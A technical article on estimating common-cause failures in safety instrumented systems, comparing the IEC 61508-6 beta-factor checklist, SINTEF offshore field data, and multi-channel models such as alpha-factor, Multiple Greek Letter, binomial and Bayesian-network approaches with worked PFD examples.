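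Near the edge of a band, however, one answer can halve β. A pair of shutdown valves with a score of 44 has a β of 10 per cent, and one more yes worth two points would lower it to 5 per cent. For the valve pair in the earlier example, that answer would lower the PFD from 9.6 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.3 × 10⁻⁴. An analyst should therefore report the score together with β, so that a reviewer can see how close the score is to a boundary and which answers put it there.

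β_D has little effect on the PFD as long as crews repair detected failures quickly. Hauge and colleagues found that they normally did so within a few days, but in several cases took weeks.

### Humphreys' method and the Unified Partial Method

In 1987, Humphreys published one of the first methods for setting a site-specific β. It uses eight factors covering design, operation and environment, weighted by expert judgement. Its highest possible β is 30 per cent, three times the limit in Annex D. Hauge and colleagues question whether 30 per cent is too high for newer technology, but they conclude from their failure reviews that 10 per cent may be too low for some facilities and several types of component.

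The Unified Partial Method, which Brand proposed in 1996 and Zitrou and Bedford later developed, is the standard approach in the British nuclear industry and little known elsewhere. Its eight factors are:

- environmental control
- environmental tests
- analysis
- safety culture
- separation
- redundancy and diversity
- understanding
- operator interaction

These factors overlap heavily with the eight groups in Annex D, but the scoring differs. The analyst rates the system on each factor, and each rating has a score that reflects the factor's weight. Dividing the sum of the scores by a constant gives β. A better rating on any factor therefore always lowers β, if only slightly, whereas in Annex D it may have no effect.

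A sum also treats each factor's benefit as independent of the other factors. In practice, the factors influence one another. For instance, good written procedures help less where nobody has time to follow them. A later version of the method uses an influence diagram to represent these interactions.

All of these methods use weights that experts chose, so the choice between them matters less than it may seem. With a finer scale, every improvement changes the estimated beta, but the size of the change may still be wrong. Only failure records can show whether plants with good scores have fewer common-cause failures.

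### Which edition applies

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-6 is still the latest published edition. IEC (2025) circulated a draft of the third edition for a vote that closed in June 2025, but the draft carries a warning against using it for reference. The German standards institute's catalogue (DIN, 2026) lists the 2026 German draft as having the same text.

The draft keeps the Annex D checklist, now with one scoring table for sensors and final elements and another for logic. IEC lists two new methods among the main technical changes, one for redundant devices on a single circuit board and one for complex semiconductors. Once the new edition appears, an analyst should compare its points and bands with those in the 2010 edition before reusing an old score.

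Part 2 of the standard, which contains the requirements for the equipment itself, is further ahead. Voting on its third edition closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The new edition introduces requirements on common-cause failures in an Annex E. This could change how the standard treats these failures more than the revised checklist does, since Annex D only offers guidance.

### What IEC 61511 requires

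IEC (2026) currently sells the 2016 edition of IEC 61511-1 with its 2017 amendment. The standard requires the calculated failure probability to include common-cause failures but does not prescribe a value of β or a particular checklist, so an analyst may use the one in Annex D of IEC 61508-6.

The standard requires reliability data to be credible, traceable and documented, and to come from field experience with similar devices in a similar operating environment. The analyst must also account for uncertainty in the data. A score from Annex D is traceable, but it reflects judgement more than experience, so the analyst needs some comparison with field failures to justify the result.

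IEC 61511 also requires designers to assess common causes that could affect several layers of protection, such as the control system and the SIS. This assessment may be qualitative. A β for two valves would not suffice, because it describes only the dependence between those valves.

### What SINTEF found on six installations

Until 2015, the petroleum industry took its values of β mostly from expert judgement and nuclear data. To replace them, Hauge and colleagues used their 12,000 maintenance notifications, which covered three to four years at each of the six installations. They reviewed these in meetings of three to five days with the plants' specialists, who could explain entries too brief to classify. Many of the multiple failures they found had never been recorded by the plants as common-cause failures, even where the same fault had shown up in test after test.

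The results were well above the values in SINTEF's 2013 data handbook. The table gives the handbook value, the value the researchers recommended instead, and three estimates of β they calculated from the same records.

| Equipment | Handbook, 2013 | Recommended in 2015 | β₁ | β₂ | β₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 5% | 12% | 24% | 10% | 16% |
| Blowdown valves | 5% | 12% | 23% | 13% | 15% |
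| Fire dampers | 5% | 20% | 52% | 36% | 37% |
| Pressure safety valves | 5% | 11% | 22% | 16% | 11% |
| Gas detectors | 7% | 15% | 27% | 16% | 16% |
| Fire detectors | 7% | 15% | 29% | 26% | 15% |
| Level transmitters | 6% | 15% | 24% | 13% | 18% |
| Pressure transmitters | 6% | 15% | 30% | 21% | 19% |
| Temperature and flow transmitters | 6% | 15% | 43% | 33% | 33% |

For shutdown valves, the increase in beta from 5 to 12 per cent moves the earlier example pair from SIL 3 to SIL 2. Every recommended value also exceeds 10 per cent, the maximum Annex D allows for a pair of sensors or final elements.

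The researchers gave most weight to β₃ but adjusted it by judgement. They had very few common-cause events for temperature and flow transmitters, so they used the same value as for the other transmitters. They recommended 20 per cent for fire dampers, although the lowest estimate was 36 per cent. Six dampers on one air inlet had failed a test together. Nobody investigated further, and the same six failed again two years later. Those 12 failures are more than half of the 23 common-cause damper failures, so much of the high estimate comes from a problem at one air inlet.

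The shutdown valve data are just as uneven. Twelve events disabled 68 valves, but three of the events account for 40 of them. In one, 19 valves closed too slowly because of badly designed hydraulic connections. In another, 11 valves were of the wrong type. The third affected all ten of one facility's riser valves, which isolate the platform from its pipelines. They closed under normal pressure but not under low pressure, when they must also close. All three events involved design or equipment faults, and measures against systematic failures should have prevented at least the first two. The low values in the Annex D table depend on such measures, so the higher field values are not surprising.

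The estimate for shutdown valves also varied widely among the six installations, from 5 per cent to 40 per cent. At the same failure rate, the example pair would have a PFD of 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ with the lower value and 3.5 × 10⁻³ with the higher one. Hauge and colleagues therefore supply a checklist for each type of equipment, so that a plant can adjust the average beta to its own conditions. They based the checklist weights on the recorded causes. For shutdown valves, they attributed 45 per cent of the common-cause problem to design, 35 per cent to operation, maintenance and modifications, and 20 per cent to the environment.

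Many of the valves used to estimate these values had no redundant partner in their safety functions. The study still recorded a common-cause failure when two of them failed together in different parts of the plant. Two valves that close the same pipe might share more causes of failure than these did, or fewer if the designer deliberately made them different.

An analyst should take β from the same kind of data as the failure rate, or at least compare the common-cause rates that the two sources give. The records contain 279 DU failures of shutdown valves in 25.2 million operating hours, a rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. More than half of the failures on valves other than riser valves were cases of closing too slowly. With β at 12 per cent, the rate from the records gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ common-cause failures per hour, while the rate in the earlier example, 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, gives only 2.4 ×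 10⁻⁷.

The 2021 edition of SINTEF's data handbook is the place to start for generic values. The 2015 study is still a useful benchmark because it shows the counts behind the percentages.

### Three estimates from the same transmitters

The level transmitter data illustrate how the three estimates are derived. Hauge and colleagues recorded 54 DU failures among the 346 level transmitters on the six installations. Of these failures, 41 occurred singly and the other 13 occurred in three common-cause events, which disabled nine, two and two transmitters.

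The estimate β₁ is the share of failed transmitters that failed in a common-cause event:

β₁ = 13/54 = 24%

β₁ follows the usual definition of β, but it is likely to be too high for a particular pair. Suppose nine transmitters stand close together and a common cause disables two of them. The other seven still work, but β₁ counts each failure as if the other transmitter in any pair had also failed.

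The estimate β₂ treats every common-cause event as the failure of exactly two transmitters:

β₂ = (2 × 3)/(41 + 2 × 3) = 6/47 = 13%

Large events then have no more influence than small ones. Hauge and colleagues consider this optimistic, because the event with nine failures would have disabled any pair among those nine. Both β₁ and β₂ come from guidance by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

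The estimate β₃ comes from work by Hokstad, who co-wrote the SINTEF study. It is the probability that, if one transmitter has failed, another specific transmitter in its group has failed from the same cause. For a pair, this is the same as the ordinary β. In a larger group, it also takes account of the transmitters that survived. If Y out of n transmitters fail in an event, then for each failed transmitter, Y − 1 of the n − 1 others have also failed. The estimate is the average of (Y − 1)/(n − 1) over all the failed transmitters.

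The researchers assumed that every group had nine members. The 41 single failures then contribute zero, because none of the eight others failed. The nine failures in the largest event contribute 1 each, because all the others failed. The four failures in the two small events contribute 1/8 each. The average is

β₃ = (41 × 0 + 9 × 1 + 4 × 1/8)/54 = 9.5/54 = 18%

In general, for groups of equal size, the formula is

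β₃ = Σ Y(Y − 1) / [(n − 1) Σ Y]

where the sums run over all failure events, including single failures.

### Why the assumed group size matters

The records did not show which transmitters belonged to the same group. Hauge and colleagues noticed that common-cause failures usually affected components close to each other, so they set the size of every group to the number of failures in the largest event. This is the smallest single size that fits the data, and it gives the highest estimate. Larger groups give the following values for the same 54 failures.

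| Assumed group size | β₃ |
|---|---|
| 9 | 18% |
| 12 | 13% |
| 20 | 7% |
| 30 | 5% |

The estimate falls because a larger group includes more transmitters that kept working. If nine transmitters fail in a group of nine, the cause reached the whole group, but if the same nine fail in a group of 30, 21 others with a similar exposure kept working. The installation with the fewest level transmitters has roughly 30, so the last row is equivalent to treating a whole small installation as one group.

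Groups can also differ in size. If the largest event struck a group of nine and every other failure occurred in a pair, the more general formula in the SINTEF study,

β₃ = Σ [Y(Y − 1)/(n(n − 1))] / Σ [Y/n]

gives 3/23.5, or 13 per cent. Here each event has its own group size n. The failures are the same as before, so the drop from 18 per cent comes entirely from an assumption about equipment that the records do not describe.

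The three estimates lie between 13 and 24 per cent, and most of the disagreement comes from the single event with nine failures, all at one installation. Without it, 45 failures remain, four of them in two common-cause events. The largest remaining event has two failures, so the researchers' rule gives a group size of two, and β₁, β₂ and β₃ all equal 4/45, or 9 per cent.

The estimate is also statistically uncertain, since a count of three common-cause events is compatible with a long-run average of about one to eight over the same period. An analyst who uses a beta of 15 per cent for level transmitters should therefore repeat the calculation with perhaps 5 and 25 per cent and check whether the design still meets its target.

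Plants could reduce this uncertainty with little effort. When a crew finds a common-cause failure, they should record which similar components had the same exposure and still worked. Without that record, nobody can later work out how many components were exposed.

### Adapting the checklist for railways

According to Govardhan Rao, the European railway standards EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129 require engineers to consider common-cause failures but do not prescribe a method for quantifying them. Companies such as the train manufacturer Alstom have therefore used the IEC 61508 checklist for years.

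Her thesis combines three papers she wrote with Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat. The first, from 2023, is a literature review that found 20 different beta-factor models, most of them adaptations of Fleming's original for a particular industry or project. The second, from 2024, adds 33 questions to the 37 in Annex D, along with scores for safety culture and for how susceptible a system is to common causes. Engineers can add questions as technology changes, which Govardhan Rao considers necessary for AI and for 3D-printed components. She and her co-authors applied the extended method to one realistic system. This shows that engineers can use it, but testing whether its values are more accurate would require failure records.

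The third paper, from 2025, does use records. It identifies common-cause failures among historical railway safety events, traces their root causes, and compares these with the eight groups in Annex D. Most of the causes were operational, whereas the standard, according to the paper, emphasises design. Design was the largest category for shutdown valves on the Norwegian installations, so the weights that suit an oil platform may not suit a railway. Some of the difference could also come from the data, since safety events probably include fewer of the hidden failures that crews find in routine tests.

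Govardhan Rao also states that the IEC checklist often gives conservative estimates, which can lead designers to add unnecessary safety measures. Hauge and colleagues found the opposite in oil and gas, where observed values were above the checklist's upper limit. Both may be right about their own industry, but justifying a lower β for railways would require counts of single and common-cause failures comparable to SINTEF's.

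Checklist values and field values of β are easily confused. In one example, the thesis assigns a β of 13.3 per cent to a pair of diesel generators and attributes the figure to the checklist, but Annex D cannot give more than 10 per cent for a pair. The figure is almost certainly field data, because the thesis earlier gives the same value as the one Fleming derived from the operating records of diesel generators in American nuclear plants.

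## Three or more channels, partial failures and unlike channels

A common cause can disable two valves out of three and leave the third working. The beta-factor model omits such partial failures, so for three channels the common-cause rate is βλ whether the function needs one working channel or two. Under this model, a third valve in series adds no protection against common causes, and a 2oo3 group, which fails when any two channels fail, is no more exposed to them than a pair.

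PDS is a reliability method that the Norwegian offshore industry uses widely. In the 2003 edition of its handbook, Hokstad and Corneliussen describe how an engineer can work around the problem by choosing a different β for each arrangement, for example 1 per cent for 1oo3, 5 per cent for 1oo2 and 10 per cent for 2oo3. The models below use explicit rates for partial failures instead of these guessed values.

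### Three rates in place of one fraction

Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, start from what engineers call the basic parameter model. For three identical channels it has three rates:

- q₁, the rate at which one particular channel fails alone
- q₂, the rate at which two particular channels fail together while the third survives
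- q₃, the rate at which all three fail together

Channel A can fail alone, with B, with C, or with both, so its total failure rate is

λ = q₁ + 2q₂ + q₃

Common causes disable a 1oo3 group at rate q₃ and a 2oo3 group at rate 3q₂ + q₃, because there are three possible pairs. Any given pair fails together at rate q₂ + q₃. Dividing this rate by λ gives the pairwise β, which is the ordinary β of a two-channel system. The beta-factor model is the special case in which q₂ is zero.

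### Voting factors in PDS and IEC 61508-6

PDS keeps the β of a pair and multiplies it by a factor C that depends on the voting:

Common-cause rate of the group = C · β · λ

Hokstad and Corneliussen assume that a common cause which disables two particular channels also disables the third in 30 per cent of cases, so q₃ is 0.3βλ and q₂ is 0.7βλ. The factor is then 0.3 for a 1oo3 group and 3 × 0.7 + 0.3, or 2.4, for a 2oo3 group. For four channels, the handbook gives 0.15 for 1oo4, 0.8 for 2oo4 and 4.0 for 3oo4. The handbook describes the 30 per cent figure as somewhat arbitrary, but far more realistic than the 100 per cent that the beta-factor model implies.

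Annex D of IEC 61508-6 has its own factors in the 2010 edition, 0.5 for 1oo3 and 1.5 for 2oo3.

The table applies these factors to three valves with λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, yearly tests and a β of 5 per cent. Three valves in series form a 1oo3 group. The 2oo3 results apply to any three channels with this failure rate when two must work, which is more common for transmitters than for valves. The independent term is ((1 − β)λτ)³/4 for 1oo3, or 0.01 × 10⁻⁴. For 2oo3 it is ((1 − β)λτ)², or 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, three times the term for one pair.

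| Model | Factor, 1oo3 | PFD, 1oo3 | Factor, 2oo3 | PFD, 2oo3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta factor alone | 1 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| IEC 61508-6 (2010) | 0.5 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| PDS (2003), third channel fails in 30% of cases | 0.3 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 | 13.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Same reasoning with 50% | 0.5 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 | 11.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

Two of these valves together had a PFD of 5.3 × 10⁻⁴. Adding a third lowers that by only a sixth under the beta factor alone, but by three quarters with the PDS factor. For 2oo3 voting, the PDS factor raises the PFD, which moves the group from the SIL 3 band into SIL 2.

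If g is the share of double failures that also reach the third channel, the factors for identical channels must be g for 1oo3 and 3 − 2g for 2oo3. The PDS values satisfy this rule, but the IEC values do not, because their 1oo3 factor of 0.5 would require a 2oo3 factor of 2.0. The IEC factor may therefore somewhat understate the risk of common-cause failure in a 2oo3 group. Hauge and colleagues updated the PDS model in the 2010 edition, so new calculations should use the factors in the current handbook. The last row of the table shows how much the results change when only g varies.

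The voting factors also omit the case in which a common cause disables two valves and the third fails independently before the next test. With the PDS rates, including this case would add about 0.1 × 10⁻⁴, or 7 per cent, to the 1oo3 result.

### The Multiple Greek Letter model

*UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models* (Rowlands and El-Shanawany, 2014) lists three main common-cause models in the nuclear industry: the beta factor, the Multiple Greek Letter model and the alpha-factor model.

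The Multiple Greek Letter model adds one conditional probability for each further channel. Here β is the fraction of a channel's failures whose cause also disables at least one other channel. Of those shared failures, γ is the fraction whose cause disables at least two others. A group of four needs a third letter, δ, for the fraction of these that reach at least three others. For three channels, the rates are

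q₁ = (1 − β)λ

q₂ = ½ · β(1 − γ)λ

q₃ = βγλ

The ½ is there because a channel that fails with exactly one other can fail with either of the remaining two. Setting γ to 1 gives the beta-factor model.

The β in these formulas is larger than the pairwise β. In the PDS example, 3.5 per cent of channel A's failures also disable only B, 3.5 per cent only C, and 1.5 per cent both. The Greek-letter β is the sum, 8.5 per cent, and γ is 1.5/8.5, or about 18 per cent. Because the two models use the same letter for different fractions, an analyst could enter the PDS values of 5 and 30 per cent by mistake. The 2oo3 factor would then be 1.35 instead of 2.4, and the calculated PFD would drop from 13.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 8.7 × 10⁻⁴, back into the SIL 3 band.

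### The alpha-factor model

An alpha factor is a fraction of events, whereas β is a fraction of channel failures. α₁ is the fraction of failure events in the group that disable exactly one channel, α₂ the fraction that disable exactly two, and so on. The valve-pair data that gave a β of 5 per cent covered 39 events, 38 single failures and one double failure, so α₂ is 1/39, or 2.6 per cent.

For three channels that a crew tests at the same time, the rates are

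q₁ = α₁λ/α_t

q₂ = α₂λ/α_t

q₃ = 3α₃λ/α_t

where α_t = α₁ + 2α₂ + 3α₃ is the average number of channels that fail per event. Troffaes and colleagues see the main benefit in the separation of λ from the alpha factors. Plants usually have plenty of data on how often a single component fails and very little on how many fail together, and the analyst can estimate each from its own records.

Staggered testing uses different formulas, q₂ = ½α₂λ and q₃ = α₃λ. According to Rowlands and El-Shanawany, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes alpha factors for staggered tests, while the risk software at Britain's gas-cooled reactors uses the formulas for simultaneous ones. Entering the published values in that software unchanged would make q₃ nearly three times too high. Dividing α₂ by 2, α₃ by 3 and so on before entering them removes almost all of the error. When Rowlands and El-Shanawany tried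 this with generic factors for a group of four, about 1.5 per cent remained.

### The binomial failure rate model

The models so far describe how many channels fail together. The binomial failure rate model also describes how that happens. Each channel fails by itself at the rate λ_ind. Non-lethal shocks arrive at the rate μ, and each shock disables every channel with probability p, independently of the others. Lethal shocks arrive at the rate ω and always disable all the channels. For three channels:

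q₁ = λ_ind + μp(1 − p)²

q₂ = μp²(1 − p)

q₃ = μp³ + ω

A power surge that sometimes destroys a transmitter is a non-lethal shock, and a fire that engulfs the whole cabinet is a lethal one. Without lethal shocks, p is also the share of double failures that reach the third channel, so the PDS assumption of 30 per cent corresponds to p = 0.3. All four models can then describe the same three valves:

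| Model | Parameters that give q₂ = 0.035λ and q₃ = 0.015λ |
|---|---|
| PDS | β = 5%, with factors 0.3 and 2.4 |
| Multiple Greek Letter | β = 8.5%, γ = 17.6% |
| Alpha factor | α₁ = 95.8%, α₂ = 3.7%, α₃ = 0.5% |
| Binomial failure rate, ω = 0 | λ_ind = 1.67 × 10⁻⁶ and μ = 1.11 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, p = 30% |

For three channels, the choice between the Greek-letter, alpha-factor and binomial models depends mostly on which parameters can be estimated from the available records. The models differ more in larger groups. The Greek-letter and alpha-factor models need another parameter for every added channel, while the binomial model needs none, because p already determines how often a shock disables four channels or ten. The binomial model therefore needs less data, but it works only if the channels respond to a shock independently and with the same probability.

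### Alpha factors from a handful of events

Records seldom show clearly whether two failures shared a cause, so nuclear analysts first convert each event into an impact vector, a list of weights for zero, one, two or more failed components. Rowlands and El-Shanawany explain that the weights reflect how close together the failures occurred, how likely a shared cause was and how badly each component had degraded. The event counts may therefore be fractions.

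In their worked example of a group of four components, 11 events disabled one component, 2 disabled two, 1 disabled three and none disabled all four. Dividing each count by the total of 14 gives alpha factors of 78.6, 14.3, 7.1 and 0 per cent.

The zero is a problem because it implies that a 1oo4 group is immune to common-cause failure. Real data can produce such zeros. Preliminary work on Britain's gas-cooled reactors, a small fleet with many unique components, gave zero for every alpha factor from α₃ upwards when the analysts used only the fleet's own records.

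The usual remedy is a Bayesian estimate, which combines the counts with a prior expectation. If t_j is the fraction that the analyst expected before seeing the data, and s is the weight of that expectation measured in events, the new estimate is

α_j = (n_j + s · t_j)/(N + s)

where n_j is the number of events with j failures and N is the total. With equal expectations of 25 per cent and a weight of four events, the example gives 66.7, 16.7, 11.1 and 5.6 per cent. Rowlands and El-Shanawany also tried updating each factor separately, which simpler software can do. The four results added up to 112 per cent, so the factors need a joint estimate.

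With so few events, the prior can determine the result. Troffaes and colleagues examine a group of four with 35 single failures, one double failure and no triple or quadruple failures. The table shows two priors for these data and the common-cause part of the PFD that would result from each for four of the example valves in a 1oo4 arrangement.

| Prior expectation for α₁ to α₄ | Weight s | α₃ | α₄ | Common-cause PFD, 1oo4 |
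|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% each | 4 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 95%, 3%, 1.5% and 0.5% | 10 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

The same 36 events give results that differ by a factor of 20, and nobody has observed the event that both results describe.

Troffaes and colleagues therefore replace the single prior with a set of priors and report the lowest and highest estimates. The analyst gives a range for each expected fraction and a range for s. They suggest setting the upper limit of s to the number of single failures in a row that would halve the analyst's highest estimate for multiple failures, and the lower limit to the number of multiple failures that would halve the lowest estimate for single failures. They consider an upper limit of 10 and a lower limit of 1 reasonable here. If the analyst assumes only that α₃ is at most 1.5 per cent and α₄ at most 0.5 per cent, the data lower these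 limits to 0.33 and 0.11 per cent, with zero still possible for both.

For the four valves, the common-cause PFD then lies between zero and about 0.4 × 10⁻⁴. This range represents the uncertainty better than either row of the table, because it does not require inferring a precise rate from an absence of quadruple failures. The upper limit still depends on the analyst's initial 0.5 per cent, and the equal prior lies far outside the permitted set. An analyst who cannot defend the 0.5 per cent therefore cannot rely on the upper limit.

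### Shock models with the same pairwise β

Data from pairs of components cannot show how a larger group behaves. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, October 2026), a study of repair policies, sets six shock models to the same pairwise β. One is the lethal-shock model, which for a whole system is the beta-factor model. Another is a binomial model in which every failure comes from a non-lethal shock. The other four have shocks of random size or a continuous stream of small shocks.

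At a pairwise β of 5 per cent, the first failure event in a system of 30 components disables 1.05 components on average in the lethal-shock model and 1.91 in the binomial model. The gap widens as β increases:

| Pairwise β | Lethal-shock model | Binomial model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 components | 1.91 components |
| 20% | 1.24 components | 6.0 components |
| 50% | 1.94 components | 15.0 components |

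Every component has the same average life in all the models, so larger batches of failures must be further apart. A system that needs all 30 components therefore lasts longer under the binomial model. The study's formulas give it a mean life 1.8 times as long as under the lethal-shock model at a β of 5 per cent, 4.8 times at 20 per cent and 7.8 times at 50 per cent. If the system needs only one of the 30, the two mean lives differ by about 4 per cent at a β of 5 per cent.

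For three valves, mean life hardly depends on the model at all. Without repair, a 1oo3 group lasts 1.81 times as long as a single valve under either model, with a difference of 0.3 per cent. Yet the PFDs are far apart:

| Three valves, pairwise β = 5% | PFD, 1oo3 | PFD, 2oo3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal-shock model | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Binomial model | 0.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 15 × 10⁻⁴ |

The mean life of one valve is 57 years, and over that time the valves mostly fail one by one. But the PFD depends on the first year after a test, when a rare triple failure is the main threat to a 1oo3 group. In this version of the binomial model, p is 5 per cent, so when two valves fail together, the third fails with them only one time in twenty. That is probably too low for valves that share a design and a maintenance crew, but it is consistent with the pairwise β, so a claim for a 1oo3 group needs some evidence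 about triple failures.

### Channels with different failure rates

When two channels have different failure rates, common-cause failures make up a different fraction of each channel's failures. The two unlike valves described earlier fail at rates of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If common causes disable both valves together at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, they account for 2.5 per cent of the first valve's failures and 10 per cent of the second's. The more reliable valve therefore has the higher β, even though it is no more vulnerable to shared causes.

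An analyst who has only a generic β of 5 per cent usually multiplies it by an average of the two rates or by the smaller one. The table includes the larger rate for comparison.

| β applied to | Common-cause rate per hour | PFD of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Larger rate | 10 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Arithmetic mean | 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Geometric mean, √(λ₁λ₂) | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Smaller rate | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

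None of these rules follows from the physics of a shared cause, and some can give impossible results. The common-cause rate cannot exceed the total failure rate of the more reliable channel. With β at 5 per cent, using the arithmetic mean of the two channels' rates gives a result that exceeds this limit when one rate is more than 39 times the other. Using the geometric mean does so when the ratio is above 400. Using the smaller rate never exceeds the limit, but it may underestimate the risk.

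A recent proposal gives each channel its own β. Nero (2025), in *An Enhanced Vesely Approach for Common Cause Failure Analysis*, defines β_i as the probability that channel i fails when a common-cause event occurs. If k failures defeat the group, the method adds up the probabilities of every combination with at least k failures:

β_eff = Σ [Π β_i (failed channels) · Π (1 − β_j) (surviving channels)]

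In Nero's example, a mechanical pressure switch, a smart transmitter and an analogue sensor have failure probabilities of 4, 8 and 5 per cent, and the group fails if at least two of them fail. The probabilities of the three double failures and the triple failure add up to 0.00888. Using the average of 5.67 per cent for all three devices gives 0.00927, so using the separate probabilities lowers the result by 4 per cent.

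A more serious problem is that Nero estimates β_i as the fraction of a channel's failures that have a common cause, but uses it as the probability that the channel fails in a common-cause event. If lightning causes 5 per cent of a transmitter's failures and destroys it at every strike, the fraction is 5 per cent but the probability is 100 per cent. The error affects even identical channels. Two of the example valves with a β of 5 per cent have a β_eff of 0.0025, which gives a common-cause PFD of 0.44 × 10⁻⁴ in Nero's formula, a tenth of the ordinary beta-factor result. Nero used synthetic inputs and warns that the method is not among those approved in IEC 61508-6. The method should not replace the beta factor in a SIL calculation.

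The underlying idea works if the analyst keeps the rate of shocks separate, as in the binomial model. If shocks arrive at the rate μ and disable the two valves with probabilities p₁ and p₂, both valves fail at the rate μp₁p₂. With one shock per million hours and probabilities of 50 and 10 per cent, this is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, the rate in the example above. However, the analyst then needs evidence for μ, p₁ and p₂, and a plant rarely has enough to estimate even one of them.

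### Components in several common-cause groups

A component can also share different causes of failure with different groups of components. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) analyses a digital system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The system has 16 identical logic processors in four divisions, each with two racks of two processors. A common cause may disable the two processors in a rack, the four in a division or all 16.

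Treating these groups as separate beta-factor calculations would count some failures more than once. Bao and colleagues instead use a modified beta-factor model with a separate fraction β_w for each group that a processor belongs to. If Q is the processor's total failure probability, then

Probability that group w fails from a common cause = β_w · Q

Probability of an independent failure = (1 − Σβ_w) · Q

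Suppose the fractions are 3 per cent for the rack, 2 per cent for the division and 1 per cent for all 16 processors. The independent share is then 94 per cent. The pairwise β is 6 per cent for two processors in the same rack, 3 per cent for two in different racks of one division, and 1 per cent for two in different divisions. A single β for all 16 would hide this difference, which is the reason for separating the divisions.

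The reactor trips if at least two divisions send the signal, so losing a rack or a whole division still leaves enough processors for a shutdown, but a cause that disables all 16 leaves none to send the signal. The fraction of failures that disable all 16, though the smallest of the three in this example, would therefore have the greatest effect on safety.

Bao and colleagues leave out causes that affect only two or three divisions because they consider location the main difference between the processors. Each group in their model fails as a whole or not at all, so modelling partial failures within a division would require more groups. They had too little operating data to estimate the fractions directly, so they used a scoring method based on Humphreys' eight factors. A more detailed set of groups would therefore also require more judgements that nobody can yet check against failures.

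## Building a Bayesian network with the shared causes in it

Beta-factor and related models describe how many channels fail together, but not why. With a Bayesian network, the analyst starts from the causes. This takes more work, but it shows which cause matters most and what removing it would achieve.

### The procedure

1. Define the failure event, with any time limit. "The valves do not stop the flow within 30 seconds of a demand" also covers valves that close too slowly.
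2. List the root causes and coupling factors. For each root cause, ask which components it can reach, and how. A cause that can reach only one component can stay inside that component's own failure probability.
3. Draw an arrow from each shared cause to every component it can disable, and from the components to the system failure. Leaving out an arrow is also a decision, because it means that the cause has no direct effect on that component.
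4. Fill in the tables. A cause needs the probability that it is present, for example from fluid samples or audits. A component needs a failure probability for every combination of causes that point to it.
5. Compute the probability of the system failure by adding up over all the states of the causes. With one or two causes this is possible by hand, and free software such as GeNIe handles larger networks.
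6. Check the results against known failure rates, first for one component and then for two together.

In the second step, the analyst should look for shared causes rather than identical damage. *Common-Cause Failure Treatment in Event Assessment* (Kelly, Shen and colleagues, 2010) describes an emergency diesel generator that fails because an insert in its exhaust valve breaks after poor maintenance. The second generator may not have that weakness, but the same poor maintenance can disable it in some other way, so an analyst who lists only broken inserts would miss the shared cause.

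### Two valves and contaminated hydraulic fluid

Suppose two shutdown valves in series use the same hydraulic fluid, and either valve can stop the flow. The system fails if neither valve closes on a demand. The root cause is fluid contamination, and the coupling factor is the shared supply. The network has a node for the fluid, an arrow from it to each valve, and an arrow from each valve to the system failure.

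The fluid is contaminated with probability 0.05. A valve fails with probability 0.1 if the fluid is contaminated and 0.004 if it is clean. Given the state of the fluid, the two valves fail independently. The analyst can therefore square each failure probability to get the chance that both valves fail in that state, then average the two results, weighted by the probability of each state.

| Fluid | Probability | One valve fails | Both valves fail | Contribution to one failing | Contribution to both failing |
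|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0050 | 5.00 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Clean | 0.95 | 0.004 | 0.000016 | 0.0038 | 0.15 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Total | 1 | | | 0.0088 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

Each valve therefore fails on 0.88 per cent of demands. If the valves were independent, both would fail with probability 0.0088², or 7.7 × 10⁻⁵, but the actual probability is almost seven times as high. The fluid is contaminated only 5 per cent of the time, but contamination is present in 57 per cent of each valve's failures and 97 per cent of the double failures.

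The network can also be used to infer the likely cause of a failure. If valve A fails, the probability that the fluid is contaminated rises from 5 to 57 per cent, and the probability that valve B fails too rises from 0.88 to 5.9 per cent. A fluid sample would then change this second probability a lot, to 10 per cent if the fluid is contaminated or 0.4 per cent if it is clean.

The last step is to check the probability for one valve. The result, 0.0088, matches the average PFD of a single valve in the earlier beta-factor example. The two would differ if an analyst took 0.0088 from plant records and entered it as the probability for clean fluid, because the records already include failures in contaminated fluid. The calculated probability for one valve would then be 0.0134, about 50% higher than the recorded value.

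For two valves, the relevant figure is how often valve B fails when valve A does, which is 5.9 per cent. This is close to the β of 5 per cent at the best of the six Norwegian installations, but about half of the 12 per cent that SINTEF recommended for shutdown valves in general. An analyst would need to either show that the plant is better than average or look for shared causes missing from the network.

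### Hidden failures between tests

The example uses fixed per-demand probabilities. A valve in clean fluid has the same 0.4 per cent chance of failing whether the last proof test was yesterday or eleven months ago, so testing more often would make no difference in the example. This may be reasonable for a valve that jams only when it moves, but it does not describe a valve that sticks open and goes unnoticed until the next test.

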